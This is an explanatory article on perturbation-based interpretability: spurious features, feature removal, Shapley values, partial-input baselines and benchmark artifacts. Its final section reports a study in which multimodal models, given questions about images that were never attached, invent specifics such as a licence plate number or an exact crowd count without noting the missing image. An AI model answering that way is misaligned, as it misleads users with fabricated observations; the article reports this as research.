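# Perturbation questions for explaining models: removing features, shifting data and adding noise

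## What it means to question a model by perturbing it

A perturbation question has the form "what would this trained model do if we changed something about its input or its data?" The person asking makes the change, runs the model again and compares the two results. Researchers use such questions to study models whose inner workings are too large to read, often because they suspect that a model gets its answers right for reasons that won't hold in other settings.

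Most of the models concerned are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, a message or a row of a table, and returns one label from a fixed list. The label depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which an algorithm adjusts during training until the classifier's labels mostly match those that people have attached to a set of examples. After training, the parameters are fixed, and the classifier is a function from inputs to labels. Perturbing it requires only access to that function. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) describes treating the model as a black box, which means feeding it inputs and reading its outputs without inspecting the parameters.

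A feature is any part or property of an input that someone can change separately. In a table of patients, it is a column, such as age. In a text, it may be a word, and in a photograph, it may be a region or the whole background.

### Core and spurious features

A core feature is part of what the label means, while a spurious feature only correlates with the label in the training data. If a photograph is labelled with a bird's species, the bird is a core feature and the water behind it is a spurious one, however often they appear together.

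"Core" and "spurious" describe a relation between a feature and a label, so one feature can be core for one label and spurious for another. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) gives an example from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. One visual feature, probably "mountain", is spurious for the classes alpine ibex, ski and marmot but core for mountain, valley and volcano. A photograph can show an ibex without mountains, for instance in a zoo, but it can hardly show a valley without slopes. Five paid workers looked at each pairing of a class with a feature, and the pairing counted as spurious if at least three of them placed the feature in the background or in a separate object.

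Somebody has to judge whether a feature is core or spurious, because the strength of its correlation with the label is not enough to tell. *FiLoRA* (2026) measured how much different features reveal about the label in RAVDESS, a set of recordings of acted emotions. Features of facial expression, which are mostly core, and surface features of the picture, which are mostly spurious, were about equally informative.

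Researchers also disagree about what "spurious" should mean. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, sorted the uses of the word in 287 papers. In 44% of the papers a correlation is spurious if it fails to generalise to new data, in 36% if it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% if it is harmful and in 18% if a human would not use it (one paper can count under several headings). Only 4% used the statistician's sense, a relation that is not causal. Defining "spurious" by what the label means falls under the relevance sense, and it leaves open who decides what the label means. Their example is an ImageNet photograph labelled "tench", in which a person poses with a fish. Only the fish counts as relevant because the list of labels has no entry for "angler", and if that entry were added, the person would become relevant too.

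The generalisation sense has an exact form in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026). Split the input into two parts, c and s, and let y be the thing to predict. Then c is core and s is spurious if two conditions hold:

- in the training data, s carries information about y that c lacks, so P(y | c, s) differs from P(y | c);
- in the data the model meets once it is in use, s carries no such information, so P(y | c, s) = P(y | c).

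The two senses mostly pick out the same features, but they can disagree. Singla and colleagues mention the class "matchstick". A flame is not part of the stick, but it may be so bright that it hides the stick completely, which makes the flame the best evidence in the picture. The flame is spurious in the relevance sense but not in the generalisation sense, as long as burning matches continue to have flames.

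### Three questions in plain words

The removal question is what the model would output if a feature were absent. Similarly, a cook who wonders what a bay leaf does for a stew can make the stew once without it.

The shift question is how well the model would do on data in which the feature and the label are no longer related as they were in training. For example, a commuter might judge how soon the train is due by the crowd on the platform. A public holiday with the same trains but no crowd would test that habit.

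Adding noise tests how much worse the model does when random disturbance blurs a feature. If it does no worse, it probably relies on something else, just as a guest in a bar who still follows every word of a friend's story when the music gets louder is probably reading lips. Singla and colleagues reason in the other direction for images, concluding that if noise in a region lowers accuracy, the model uses that region.

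Asking the three questions of a bird classifier takes different work for each. To test removal, a researcher cuts the water out of a photograph and must choose something to fill the gap, because the classifier cannot process a picture with a hole in it. To test noise, the researcher adds static over the water. Both methods produce pictures that no camera took. To test a shift in the data, the researcher collects ordinary photographs of waterbirds on land, which change only the mix of birds and backgrounds.

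### Where the idea comes from

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a single description of 26 explanation methods and traces their shared principle to the method of difference, a rule of inductive logic that the philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *A System of Logic* (1843). If the effects a, b and c follow when the circumstances A, B and C are all present, and only b and c follow when A is missing, then a is the effect of A. In Mill's example, we know that a gunshot killed a man because he was alive and well a moment before and the wound was the only change.

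The factor that makes the difference is, in Mill's wording, the cause "or an indispensable part of the cause", since A may have needed B or C to produce the effect. So if a classifier's answer changes when the water is removed, the water contributed to the answer, but perhaps only in combination with the shape of the bird.

Mill's method of difference requires two cases that are alike in all but one circumstance. Mill thought that nature very seldom supplies such a pair but that experiments almost always do. A trained classifier suits this kind of experiment very well because the same parameters process both inputs. But Mill also warned that the effect may come from the means used to make the change. For example, covering the water in a picture with a grey rectangle removes the water but also adds a rectangle, and either could change the classifier's output.

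Some properties also cannot be changed separately. Mill could not use the method to find out which property of Iceland spar, a crystal, makes it split light in two, because no other substance resembles it in every property except one. The same problem arises in tables of data, where changing a patient's age but not the year of birth creates an impossible patient. This is why the definition of a feature includes the word "separately", and why the choice of what to count as one feature affects the answer.

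Psychologists call this kind of removal a subtractive counterfactual, in which a person mentally deletes an event and imagines the outcome. *A Review of Functions of Speculative Thinking* gives the example of people who would have caught the train if they had not stopped for a drink. The review contrasts this with substitutive thinking, which swaps one event for another, as when a student imagines having studied instead of playing video games. Strictly speaking, much of what is called removal in machine learning is substitution, because some value has to replace the removed one.

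Covert and colleagues insist that perturbing a model shows what makes the model behave as it does, but not what causes the outcome in the world. Bell and Wang retell a case that illustrates the difference. A model trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several American hospitals had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient and that appears in the corner of the image. The token's position and the frequency of pneumonia both differ from hospital to hospital. Erasing the token from an image might well change the model's diagnosis, but it would not change whether the patient has pneumonia.

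### Prediction, reliance and harm

Discussions of spurious features often conflate three claims: that a feature predicts the label, that a model relies on the feature, and that this reliance does harm. Each claim can be true without the one after it. Reliance here means how much the model's output depends on the feature, whether or not the feature predicts the label well.

A feature can predict the label perfectly while a model ignores it. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) built domino-style images, with a coat or a dress in the lower half as the core feature and a spurious picture that always matched the label in the upper half. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and then blanked the upper half. Accuracy was still 98.95% when that half had shown an aeroplane or a car, but only 50.75%, about chance, when it had shown a handwritten 0 or 1.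 Both kinds of spurious picture predicted the label equally well in training, but the digits were easier to learn than the clothes and the vehicles were harder. The blanking was the same in both cases, so it can hardly account for so large a gap.

Reliance also varies from model to model. In another of their examples, a white patch sits in one bottom corner for even digits and in the other for odd ones. A plain, position-sensitive network learns to rely on the white patch's position, but a network that processes patches of the image separately and pools the results cannot distinguish the two corners, so the white patch does not harm it.

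A model can also prefer the worse predictor. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) drew images with a circle and a square whose colours each partly predicted the label. When the circle was much larger than the square, ResNet-18 tended to favour the circle even where its colour was the less reliable predictor. The researchers call how easily a model can extract a feature its "availability", and distinguish this from "predictivity", the probability that the feature alone gives the right label. Some reliance on the weaker feature can be statistically optimal, so they measure a model's bias as its reliance minus that of the best possible classifier.

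When a feature and the label nearly always agree, one can look for a model's reliance on the feature in the examples where they disagree. *UNMASK* (2026), which studies text classifiers, takes the examples that contain a cue, such as a word, but whose correct label contradicts it. If the model gives the cue's usual label more often in these examples than in those without the cue, this suggests that it relies on the cue. It doesn't prove reliance, because texts with the cue may differ from the others in other ways, so *UNMASK* uses the comparison as a screen before altering any texts.

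Whether relying on a correlation does harm is a separate question. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, and Bell and Wang point out that a model could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness, although neither causes the other. Relying on the brightness does no harm as long as both keep following the moon's phase. Bell and Wang also describe a correlation that is real and stable but still does harm. Much online abuse is aimed at minority groups, so mentions of those groups correlate with toxicity, and a filter that relies on this correlation will penalize harmless mentions.

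According to Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, a model's reliance on spurious correlations usually shows up in practice as a drop in test accuracy when the distribution changes. The drop depends both on how much the model relies on a feature and on whether that reliance hurts accuracy on the new data. A model may rely heavily on a feature and show no drop if the new data happen to preserve the correlation.

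### A model small enough to work out by hand

With artificial data one can set every property exactly, which is why Sreekumar and Boddeti use them, and with two features the sums fit on a page. Let the label y be +1 (a waterbird) or −1 (a landbird), with equal chance. The core feature is

c = y + noise,

where the noise is a draw from the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One can think of c as a blurred view of the bird. The spurious feature s is the background, +1 for water and −1 for land. It equals y with probability 0.9 and −y otherwise, independently of c given y. The model adds the two and answers with the sign of c + s.

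Its accuracy follows from two cases. When the background agrees with the bird, s = y and the sum is 2y + noise. The model then errs only if the noise exceeds 2 in the wrong direction, so it is right with probability 97.725%. When the background disagrees, s = −y, the label cancels out of the sum, and the sign of pure noise is right half the time. Altogether:

0.9 × 97.725% + 0.1 × 50% = 92.95%, or 93.0% to one decimal place.

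The background is the better predictor: the sign of s alone is right 90% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the sign of c alone. The model relies on s, because whenever c lies between −1 and +1, as it does for 47.7% of inputs, the background determines the model's output. The comparison from *UNMASK* also shows this reliance. The model classifies 50% of landbirds on water as waterbirds, compared with 2.3% of landbirds on land.

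Judged by these data alone, relying on the background is reasonable. The best possible rule adds the log-odds from the bird, 2c, to those from the background, ln(0.9/0.1) × s, or about 2.2s. Its answer is therefore the sign of c + 1.1s, which gives the background slightly more weight than the model does and is right 92.99% of the time. Whether this reliance does harm depends on how long the background keeps matching the bird in nine pictures out of ten, which can't be determined from the training data.

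## Removing a feature and scoring the effect

The bird model is right 93.0% of the time when it has both of its features. To find out how much of this it owes to the background, one can take the background away and count the correct answers again, but the result depends on how one does it. Covert and colleagues break every removal method down into three choices:

- how to remove a feature, for example by setting it to zero or by drawing another value at random;
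- which behaviour of the model to measure, for example its output for one photograph or its accuracy over a whole dataset;
- how to summarise the effects in one score per feature (an attribution), because a removal may matter more or less depending on which other features are still there.

Any option for one choice can go with any option for the others. Four widely used methods combine them as follows:

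| Method | Removal | Behaviour measured | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | zeros in one region of an image | output for one input | effect of removing each feature alone |
| Permutation importance | values shuffled between rows | performance on a dataset | effect of removing each feature alone |
| LIME | default values in images, random replacements in tables | output for one input | weights of a simple additive model |
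| SHAP | marginal or conditional removal | output for one input | Shapley value |

Permutation importance shuffles one column of a table, so that each row receives another row's value, and measures how far the model's performance falls. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many copies of one input, removes a random set of features from each copy and runs the model on all of them. It then fits an additive model to the outputs, in which each feature present adds a fixed amount. That amount is the feature's score. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a formula from game theory, explained below.

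LIME, Shapley values and occlusion are closely related. When LIME fits its additive model, it weights some altered copies of the input more heavily than others. Covert and colleagues prove that, without LIME's usual penalty on large scores, one choice of weights yields exactly the Shapley values, and another yields the effect of removing each feature alone, as in occlusion.

### Four ways to take a feature out

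Let k stand for the values of the features that stay and r for the values of those that go. The model computes f(k, r), and removal requires an output F(k) that depends on k alone. The main options are:

- **Fixed value:** F(k) = f(k, r₀), where r₀ is a constant, such as zero, the feature's mean or a grey pixel.
- **Marginal removal:** F(k) = E[f(k, R)], the average output when R comes from P(R), the distribution of the removed features in the data as a whole.
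- **Conditional removal:** F(k) = E[f(k, R) | k], the average output when R comes from P(R | k), the distribution of the removed features among inputs that share the values k.
- **Retraining:** F(k) = g(k), where g is a new model that has only ever seen the remaining features.

Suppose we want to remove age from the record of a retired patient. Marginal removal draws ages from all patients, so some draws will produce unrealistic records, such as a retired seven-year-old. Conditional removal draws ages only from patients whose other values match, most of whom will be over sixty. This produces more realistic records but is harder, because few patients may share all those values, and we then have to estimate the distribution of age given them. Retraining needs no replacement value, but the retrained model g is a different model from f, so its behaviour is only indirect evidence about f.

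Some common procedures don't fully remove the feature. Covert and colleagues point out that blurring an image leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains visible, which matters if a mountain is the suspected spurious feature. In a categorical column, LIME replaces the original value with a different one, so the replacement still carries information about the original.

### Duplicate features and the Shapley value

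Removing features one at a time can miss their importance if they duplicate each other. Take a table with two columns, x₁ and x₂, which both always equal the label (+1 or −1), and a model that answers with the sign of x₁ + x₂, which is always right. If we set x₁ to zero, the model answers with the sign of x₂ and is still always right. The same happens if we set only x₂ to zero, so both columns score zero. Yet if we set both to zero, the model can only guess, and its accuracy falls to 50%. Retraining without one of the columns doesn't help, since the new model would learn to use the other.

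We could instead start with no columns and add one. Either column alone raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, so each scores 50 points. The scores add up to 100, but the two columns together raise accuracy by only 50 points.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the earnings of a team among its members, avoids both results. Let v(S) be the chosen behaviour, here accuracy, when only the features in the set S are present, and let d be the number of features. The score of feature i is

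φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds to S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In other words, the features enter one by one in random order, and each receives the average of what it adds on entering.

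With two duplicates, x₁ comes first in half of the orders, where it adds 50 points, and second in the other half, where it adds nothing. Both x₁ and x₂ therefore score 25, and their scores add up to the 50 points that the two columns are worth together. The Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties: the scores always add up to the total, features that contribute equally get equal scores, a feature that never changes v gets zero, and when two behaviours are added together, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

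Sharing the credit takes a lot of computation. With d features there are 2^d sets, over a billion for a table of 30 columns, so software such as KernelSHAP, a general-purpose version of SHAP, uses only a sample of them. Sharing the credit also doesn't produce a reliable ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that the order of two strongly correlated features with equal effects is unstable, and that changing from marginal to conditional removal doesn't fix this.

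### The worked model with each feature removed

With the background s set to zero, the bird model predicts from the sign of c, the view of the bird, and its accuracy falls by 8.8 percentage points to 84.1%. With c set to zero, it predicts from the sign of s, and its accuracy falls by only 3.0 points to 90.0%. By this measure, the background matters more than the bird.

Now permute s instead. Each picture receives the background of another picture, which matches the bird half of the time. The model is still right in 97.725% of the matching cases and 50% of the others:

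0.5 × 97.725% + 0.5 × 50% = 73.9%.

If we permute c, each picture keeps its background and receives the view of a random bird. The same sum shows that the model's answer now agrees with the background 73.9% of the time. The background itself is right 90% of the time, so accuracy is

0.9 × 73.9% + 0.1 × 26.1% = 69.1%.

Permuting costs 19.1 points for the background and 23.9 for the bird, so now the bird matters more. The model and the data are the same as before, and only the removal method has changed. The table adds two other methods:

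| Removal method | Accuracy without the background | Accuracy without the bird |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 84.1% | 90.0% |
| Permute (marginal draw) | 73.9% | 69.1% |
| Draw given the other feature (conditional draw) | 78.4% | 84.4% |
| Retrain | 84.1% | 90.0% |

Retraining gives the same result as setting a feature to zero here only because the model is so simple. The best rule for the bird alone is the sign of c, and the best rule for the background alone is the sign of s.

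The Shapley value doesn't settle the disagreement either. Together, the two features raise accuracy 43.0 points above chance. When zeros replace the removed feature, the background's share of that gain is 24.4 points and the bird's is 18.5. When permuted values replace it, the background's share is 19.1 and the bird's is 23.9. Even with this more careful summary, which feature ranks higher depends on how the feature is removed, the first of Covert and colleagues' choices.

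The size of the effect also depends on which behaviour is measured. Setting s to zero changes the model's answer for 15.6% of pictures: 12.2% go from right to wrong and 3.4% from wrong to right. The pictures that go from wrong to right all show landbirds on water or waterbirds on land, where the background had misled the model. Accuracy falls by only the difference, 8.8 points, so it understates how often the background decides the answer.

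### Deleting information or supplying false information

Setting s to zero favours neither label, whereas shuffling s gives a definite "water" or "land" that is often wrong. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two kinds of damage that a replacement value can do. Deletion removes the information that the original value carried, and spoofing inserts false information. Spoofing may lead the model to treat the input as a different one. If the false value contradicts the rest of the input, the model may also behave in a way it never did on any training example.

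Li and Janson search for the constant replacement value with which the model performs best, to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. A value chosen without looking at the input carries no information about it, so all such replacements delete the same information. If one of them lowers performance more than the best constant does, the extra drop must come from spoofing.

Their experiments replaced components inside a model rather than its input features. They replaced components of GPT-2-small, an early language model, one at a time while it completed sentences with one of two people's names. For the median component, using the best constant did 33.0% as much damage as using the component's mean, 17.7% as much as using values from other inputs, and 11.1% as much as using zero. By these figures, most of the damage measured with the usual replacements came from spoofing.

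The same reasoning applies to input features. In the bird model, no constant does better than zero for either feature, so the drop from setting a feature to zero measures deletion. Of the 19.1 points lost by permuting the background, 8.8 come from deletion and 10.3 from spoofing. Of the 23.9 points lost by permuting the bird, only 3.0 come from deletion and 20.9 from spoofing, because a false c is often large enough to outweigh a correct background. Zero is a good choice here only because of how this model is built. In GPT-2-small, setting values to zero typically did more damage than replacing them with the mean or with a value from another input.

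### The dispute over marginal and conditional removal

Marginal and conditional removal agree when the features are independent. When they are not, the two methods lead to different Shapley values, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The dispute over which to use goes back to SHAP, whose inventors defined it with conditional removal but computed it with marginal removal as an easier approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that SHAP should have been defined with marginal removal in the first place.

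Their main example has two columns of zeros and ones that are always equal, each value occurring half of the time, and a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. For the input (1, 1), the average output with nothing known is ½ and the output with x₁ known is 1. The methods differ when only x₂ is known. Marginal removal fills in x₁ at random, which gives ½. Conditional removal fills in the x₁ that goes with x₂ = 1, which is always 1. The Shapley value of x₂ is then

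- with marginal removal: ½ × (½ − ½) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0;
- with conditional removal: ½ × (1 − ½) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ¼.

As x₁ also scores ¼ with conditional removal, the column that the model ignores receives as much credit as the one it uses.

Janzing and colleagues support marginal removal with a causal argument. A model's inputs are the causes of its output, and we can set each input by hand, however the corresponding things in the world are related. Setting x₂ leaves x₁ unchanged, and marginal removal computes the model's average output when we do this. Conditional removal computes the output we should expect after observing x₂, which also gives us information about x₁.

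This is a serious problem when looking for spurious reliance. A bird classifier might output the sign of c and not use the background at all. If it classifies a picture as a waterbird and there is water behind the bird, conditional removal would still give the background 27% of the credit, because water makes a waterbird more likely. Someone could wrongly conclude that the model relies on the background.

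The best argument for conditional removal is that marginal removal can create unrealistic inputs, such as a person under 16 with a driving licence. Rozenfeld (2024) gives this example in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, despite favouring marginal removal. The training data included no such person, so training did not determine what the model should output, and its output may be strange. Rozenfeld regards this as a practical problem that one can often reduce, but considers it an error of principle to credit features the model doesn't use, as conditional removal can.

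Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that the impossible inputs are reason enough to avoid marginal removal. They generated artificial outliers in which five of twenty features broke a pattern that the other fifteen followed, and trained a model that detected every outlier. A correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores. With marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations failed this test when the data had very little noise, and two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional removal failed far less often.

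They also showed how marginal removal can hide a bias. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the sex column. The new model matched the old one's predictions on 98.5% of the data, but its marginal score for sex was zero. Other columns can reveal a person's sex, so a model can stop using the sex column and still treat men and women differently. The conditional scores were similar for both models.

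If f(k, r) estimates the probability of a label given all the features, F(k) should ideally estimate its probability given the features that remain. Covert and colleagues prove that, for a given distribution of the data, only conditional removal makes these estimates consistent with each other under the laws of probability. Frye and colleagues tested a related prediction with survey data on drug use. They trained 1,024 models, one for every subset of ten features, and found that the average gain in accuracy from adding a feature agreed with its conditional score in a single model trained on all ten.

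But a score that agrees with retraining measures how informative a feature is, whereas Janzing and colleagues wanted to know whether the model uses it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the application. Marginal removal seems the better starting point for measuring reliance, since a column that the model ignores always scores zero. A zero rules out dependence on that column, but the model may still depend on the same information in other columns, as the census example shows.

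Conditional removal also has practical problems. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that the resulting scores are highly sensitive to sparse data. If only one patient in a table weighs exactly 71.3 kg, conditioning on that weight leaves only that patient's row, so the weight seems to determine the whole prediction.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise that sets features by hand, as in marginal removal, but averages only over results that fall in a region of realistic inputs. In practice, a second classifier identifies which inputs are realistic, so the scores depend on its accuracy.

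In November 2025, Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, went further and proposed that an attribution is valid only if it comes from unmodified, real data points. LIME fails this condition because it makes up its neighbouring inputs, and so do the usual versions of SHAP, which mix values from different rows. Shapley values from retrained models pass, but are too expensive to compute for most tables. Li and Ting's own method, DFAX, takes the model's predictions on a real dataset and never runs the model again. The score of a feature is

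(density of its value among inputs that the model puts in the predicted class) − (density of its value among all other inputs).

When a landbird classifier labels a picture "landbird" and the background is land, DFAX gives the background a high score if land is common among pictures with that label and rare among the rest. Li and Ting's best argument is that a model will be used on real inputs, so its behaviour on impossible ones is mostly irrelevant. But DFAX can't distinguish a feature that the model uses from one that only occurs alongside it. In Janzing and colleagues' example, x₁ and x₂ have the same values in every row, so they must receive the same score. Finding out which one the model uses requires artificial rows in which their values differ.

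Both methods remain in use despite the dispute. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used tools such as TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision-tree models, default to marginal removal. It isn't clear how much the choice matters to the people who read the scores. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight variants of the Shapley value that represent an absent feature in different ways. The study covered 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. None of the variants improved participants' performance compared with no explanation, although explanations made them more confident.

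### Retraining without a spurious feature

Retraining a model without a feature creates no impossible inputs. But retraining to remove a spurious feature can make the model worse, even when the core features fully determine the label and the spurious feature adds no information (Khani and Liang, 2020, *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*).

The proof concerns noiseless linear regression with fewer training examples than features. Many rules then fit the training data perfectly, and the proof assumes that training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the simplest example, the true rule is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are core features, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂ for some number α. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2.

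Without s, the rule that fits with the smallest sum of squared weights is 2z₁, which ignores z₂ because z₂ never varied in training. With s, the rule z₁ + s also fits, and its squared weights add up to 2 instead of 4. Substituting for s turns this rule into 2z₁ + αz₂, so the spurious feature gives z₂ a weight of α. Removing s introduces an error if α = 2, because that weight is exactly right, but helps if α = −2, because that weight is worse than ignoring z₂. In this example, removal increases the error whenever α lies strictly between 0 and 4.

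In general, removing a spurious feature increases the error if the feature and the label are related in a similar way in the directions that the training data cover and in those they don't, and if the relation also meets a condition on its strength. Groups of people or pictures vary in different directions, so removing the same feature can help one group and harm another. Making the feature and the label statistically independent in the data doesn't guarantee that removal will help.

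Khani and Liang found the same pattern in neural networks, to which the proof doesn't apply. With 1,000 labelled photographs of celebrities, they trained one network to recognise lipstick from the photograph together with a label for earrings, and another without the earrings label:

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with earrings label | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
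| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy fell by one point, while accuracy rose by almost 26 points for people with only earrings and fell by almost 11 for people with both. Whether the removal was an improvement depends on which group one cares about. The small training set matters here, since in a similar experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the two kinds of model shrank as Khani and Liang added training data.

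The one-point drop would also be a poor measure of how much the original network relied on the earrings label, because the retrained network had learned to predict without it. When Khani and Liang kept the original network and gave each photograph whichever label led to the worse prediction, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 66.7%.

A retrained model may also rely more on another spurious feature. Khani and Liang trained a network that had labels for both hair colour and earrings, then trained a new one without hair colour. Accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick, already the group with the lowest accuracy, fell from 37.0% to 33.3% because the new network relied more on earrings.

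## Testing models with most of the input missing

Setting the background to zero lowered the bird model's accuracy by 8.8 points. A partial-input test removes much more, withholding a part of the input that the task should require, such as the picture when the question is about a picture. If accuracy stays well above chance, the rest of the input must contain clues to the answer.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the test in four steps:

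1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every example in the training set and the test set down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the cut-down training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the cut-down test set.

Researchers usually compare the result with the accuracy of always giving the most common label. Many now skip the training and run an existing model without the picture, which they call a blind test. The four-step test measures how many clues the data contain, while a blind test measures how well one model does without the picture.

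### Sentences that give away their label

Much of the early work concerned natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The hypothesis "A man is asleep" is true given some premises and false given others, so the hypothesis alone should not be enough to determine the label.

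In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained models on only the hypotheses from ten datasets. On six of them, the models were more accurate than always guessing the most common label. On SNLI, the largest dataset, the hypothesis-only model was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for the most common label. On SPR, it reached 86.6%, higher than the best published result at the time, 80.6%.

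Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, traced the clues in SNLI to the habits of the paid workers who wrote its hypotheses. Each worker read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. To contradict a premise, workers often used words such as "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The word "cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many premises described photographs of dogs.

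Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into Easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and Hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences was right on 93.4% of the Easy examples but only 72.7% of the Hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues in the hypothesis. But 72.7% is also evidence that the model used the premise, since guessing would get about a third of the Hard examples right and the hypothesis-only classifier gets none right by definition.

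### Cutting an input down to almost nothing

Testers can use the model's confidence to choose what to withhold, instead of deciding in advance. Input reduction, a method from *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018), repeatedly deletes the word that matters least to the model's confidence and stops before the answer changes. One example paired a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla with the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The question shrank to "did", and the model still gave the right answer, with its confidence up from 0.78 to 0.91. People did much worse with reduced questions, and their accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 76.1% to 40.6%.

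This result does not show that the model relied on the word "did". Feng and colleagues attribute it to overconfidence, because training had not taught the model to be less sure about broken questions. The early deletions are more informative. In a question about where the Broncos, a football team, had practised, the first word removed was "Broncos". The question no longer identified a team, yet the model's confidence hardly changed, which shows a fault in how it read the original question.

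Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied a similar procedure to pixels. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they kept the 5% of pixels in each picture that mattered most to the model and set the rest to zero. A ResNet-18 classified 94.8% of these reduced pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% of the full pictures, while four people classified 19.2% of a sample of the reduced pictures correctly. In ImageNet, about 9% of a picture's pixels were enough on average for another classifier to be at least 90% confident. Those pixels were concentrated near the borders, and in a picture of a giant panda they included bamboo.

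With a random 5% of the pixels, the same ResNet-18 scored 10.1%, which is chance level. Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on only the pixels chosen by the search. These networks scored 95.0% on test pictures reduced in the same way, and Carter and colleagues concluded that the chosen pixels contain real patterns in the data. However, the search had used the whole picture and the model's own prediction, so the choice of pixels can carry information about the class, and the new networks may have learned partly from that.

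### Questions about pictures that nobody attached

Multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text, have renewed interest in these tests. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) began by testing how such models respond to questions about a missing picture. They wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions with ten in each of 20 categories, and sent the questions without images. A response counted as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

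Every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. One response gave the number of a Texas licence plate, and another counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When the researchers added a commonly used instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%. GPT-5 judged the responses and looked only for missing caveats, so the rate measures how often a model fails to object. It doesn't show what the model does with a real image.

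The next experiment used six benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. Three cover general and academic subjects (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three cover medicine and microscopy (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on all six, with and without the images, and computed

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

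Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end. Accuracy without images was greater than the amount that images added in all but two cases, both for Gemini 3 Pro, although Asadi and colleagues write that this was true for every model and benchmark. On MicroVQA, for instance, Gemini 3 Pro answered 32% of the questions correctly without images and 69% with them, so the images added 37 points.

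They also trained a "super-guesser" from Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images. They used 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, the super-guesser beat every frontier model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It had no medical evidence to work from, so its score shows how much the wording of the questions and options reveals about the answers. The radiologists had not studied 100,000 such questions to learn those patterns.

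Finally, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks, and in 23 of 30 subjects on MMMU-Pro. They suggest that a model that behaves as if it had an image uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing openly. They acknowledge that this is speculative, and the evidence comes from one model and one wording of the instruction. But the model had the same information about each question whether it was guessing openly or behaving as if it had the image, so a benchmark designer who asks models to guess may underestimate how many questions they can answer without the image.

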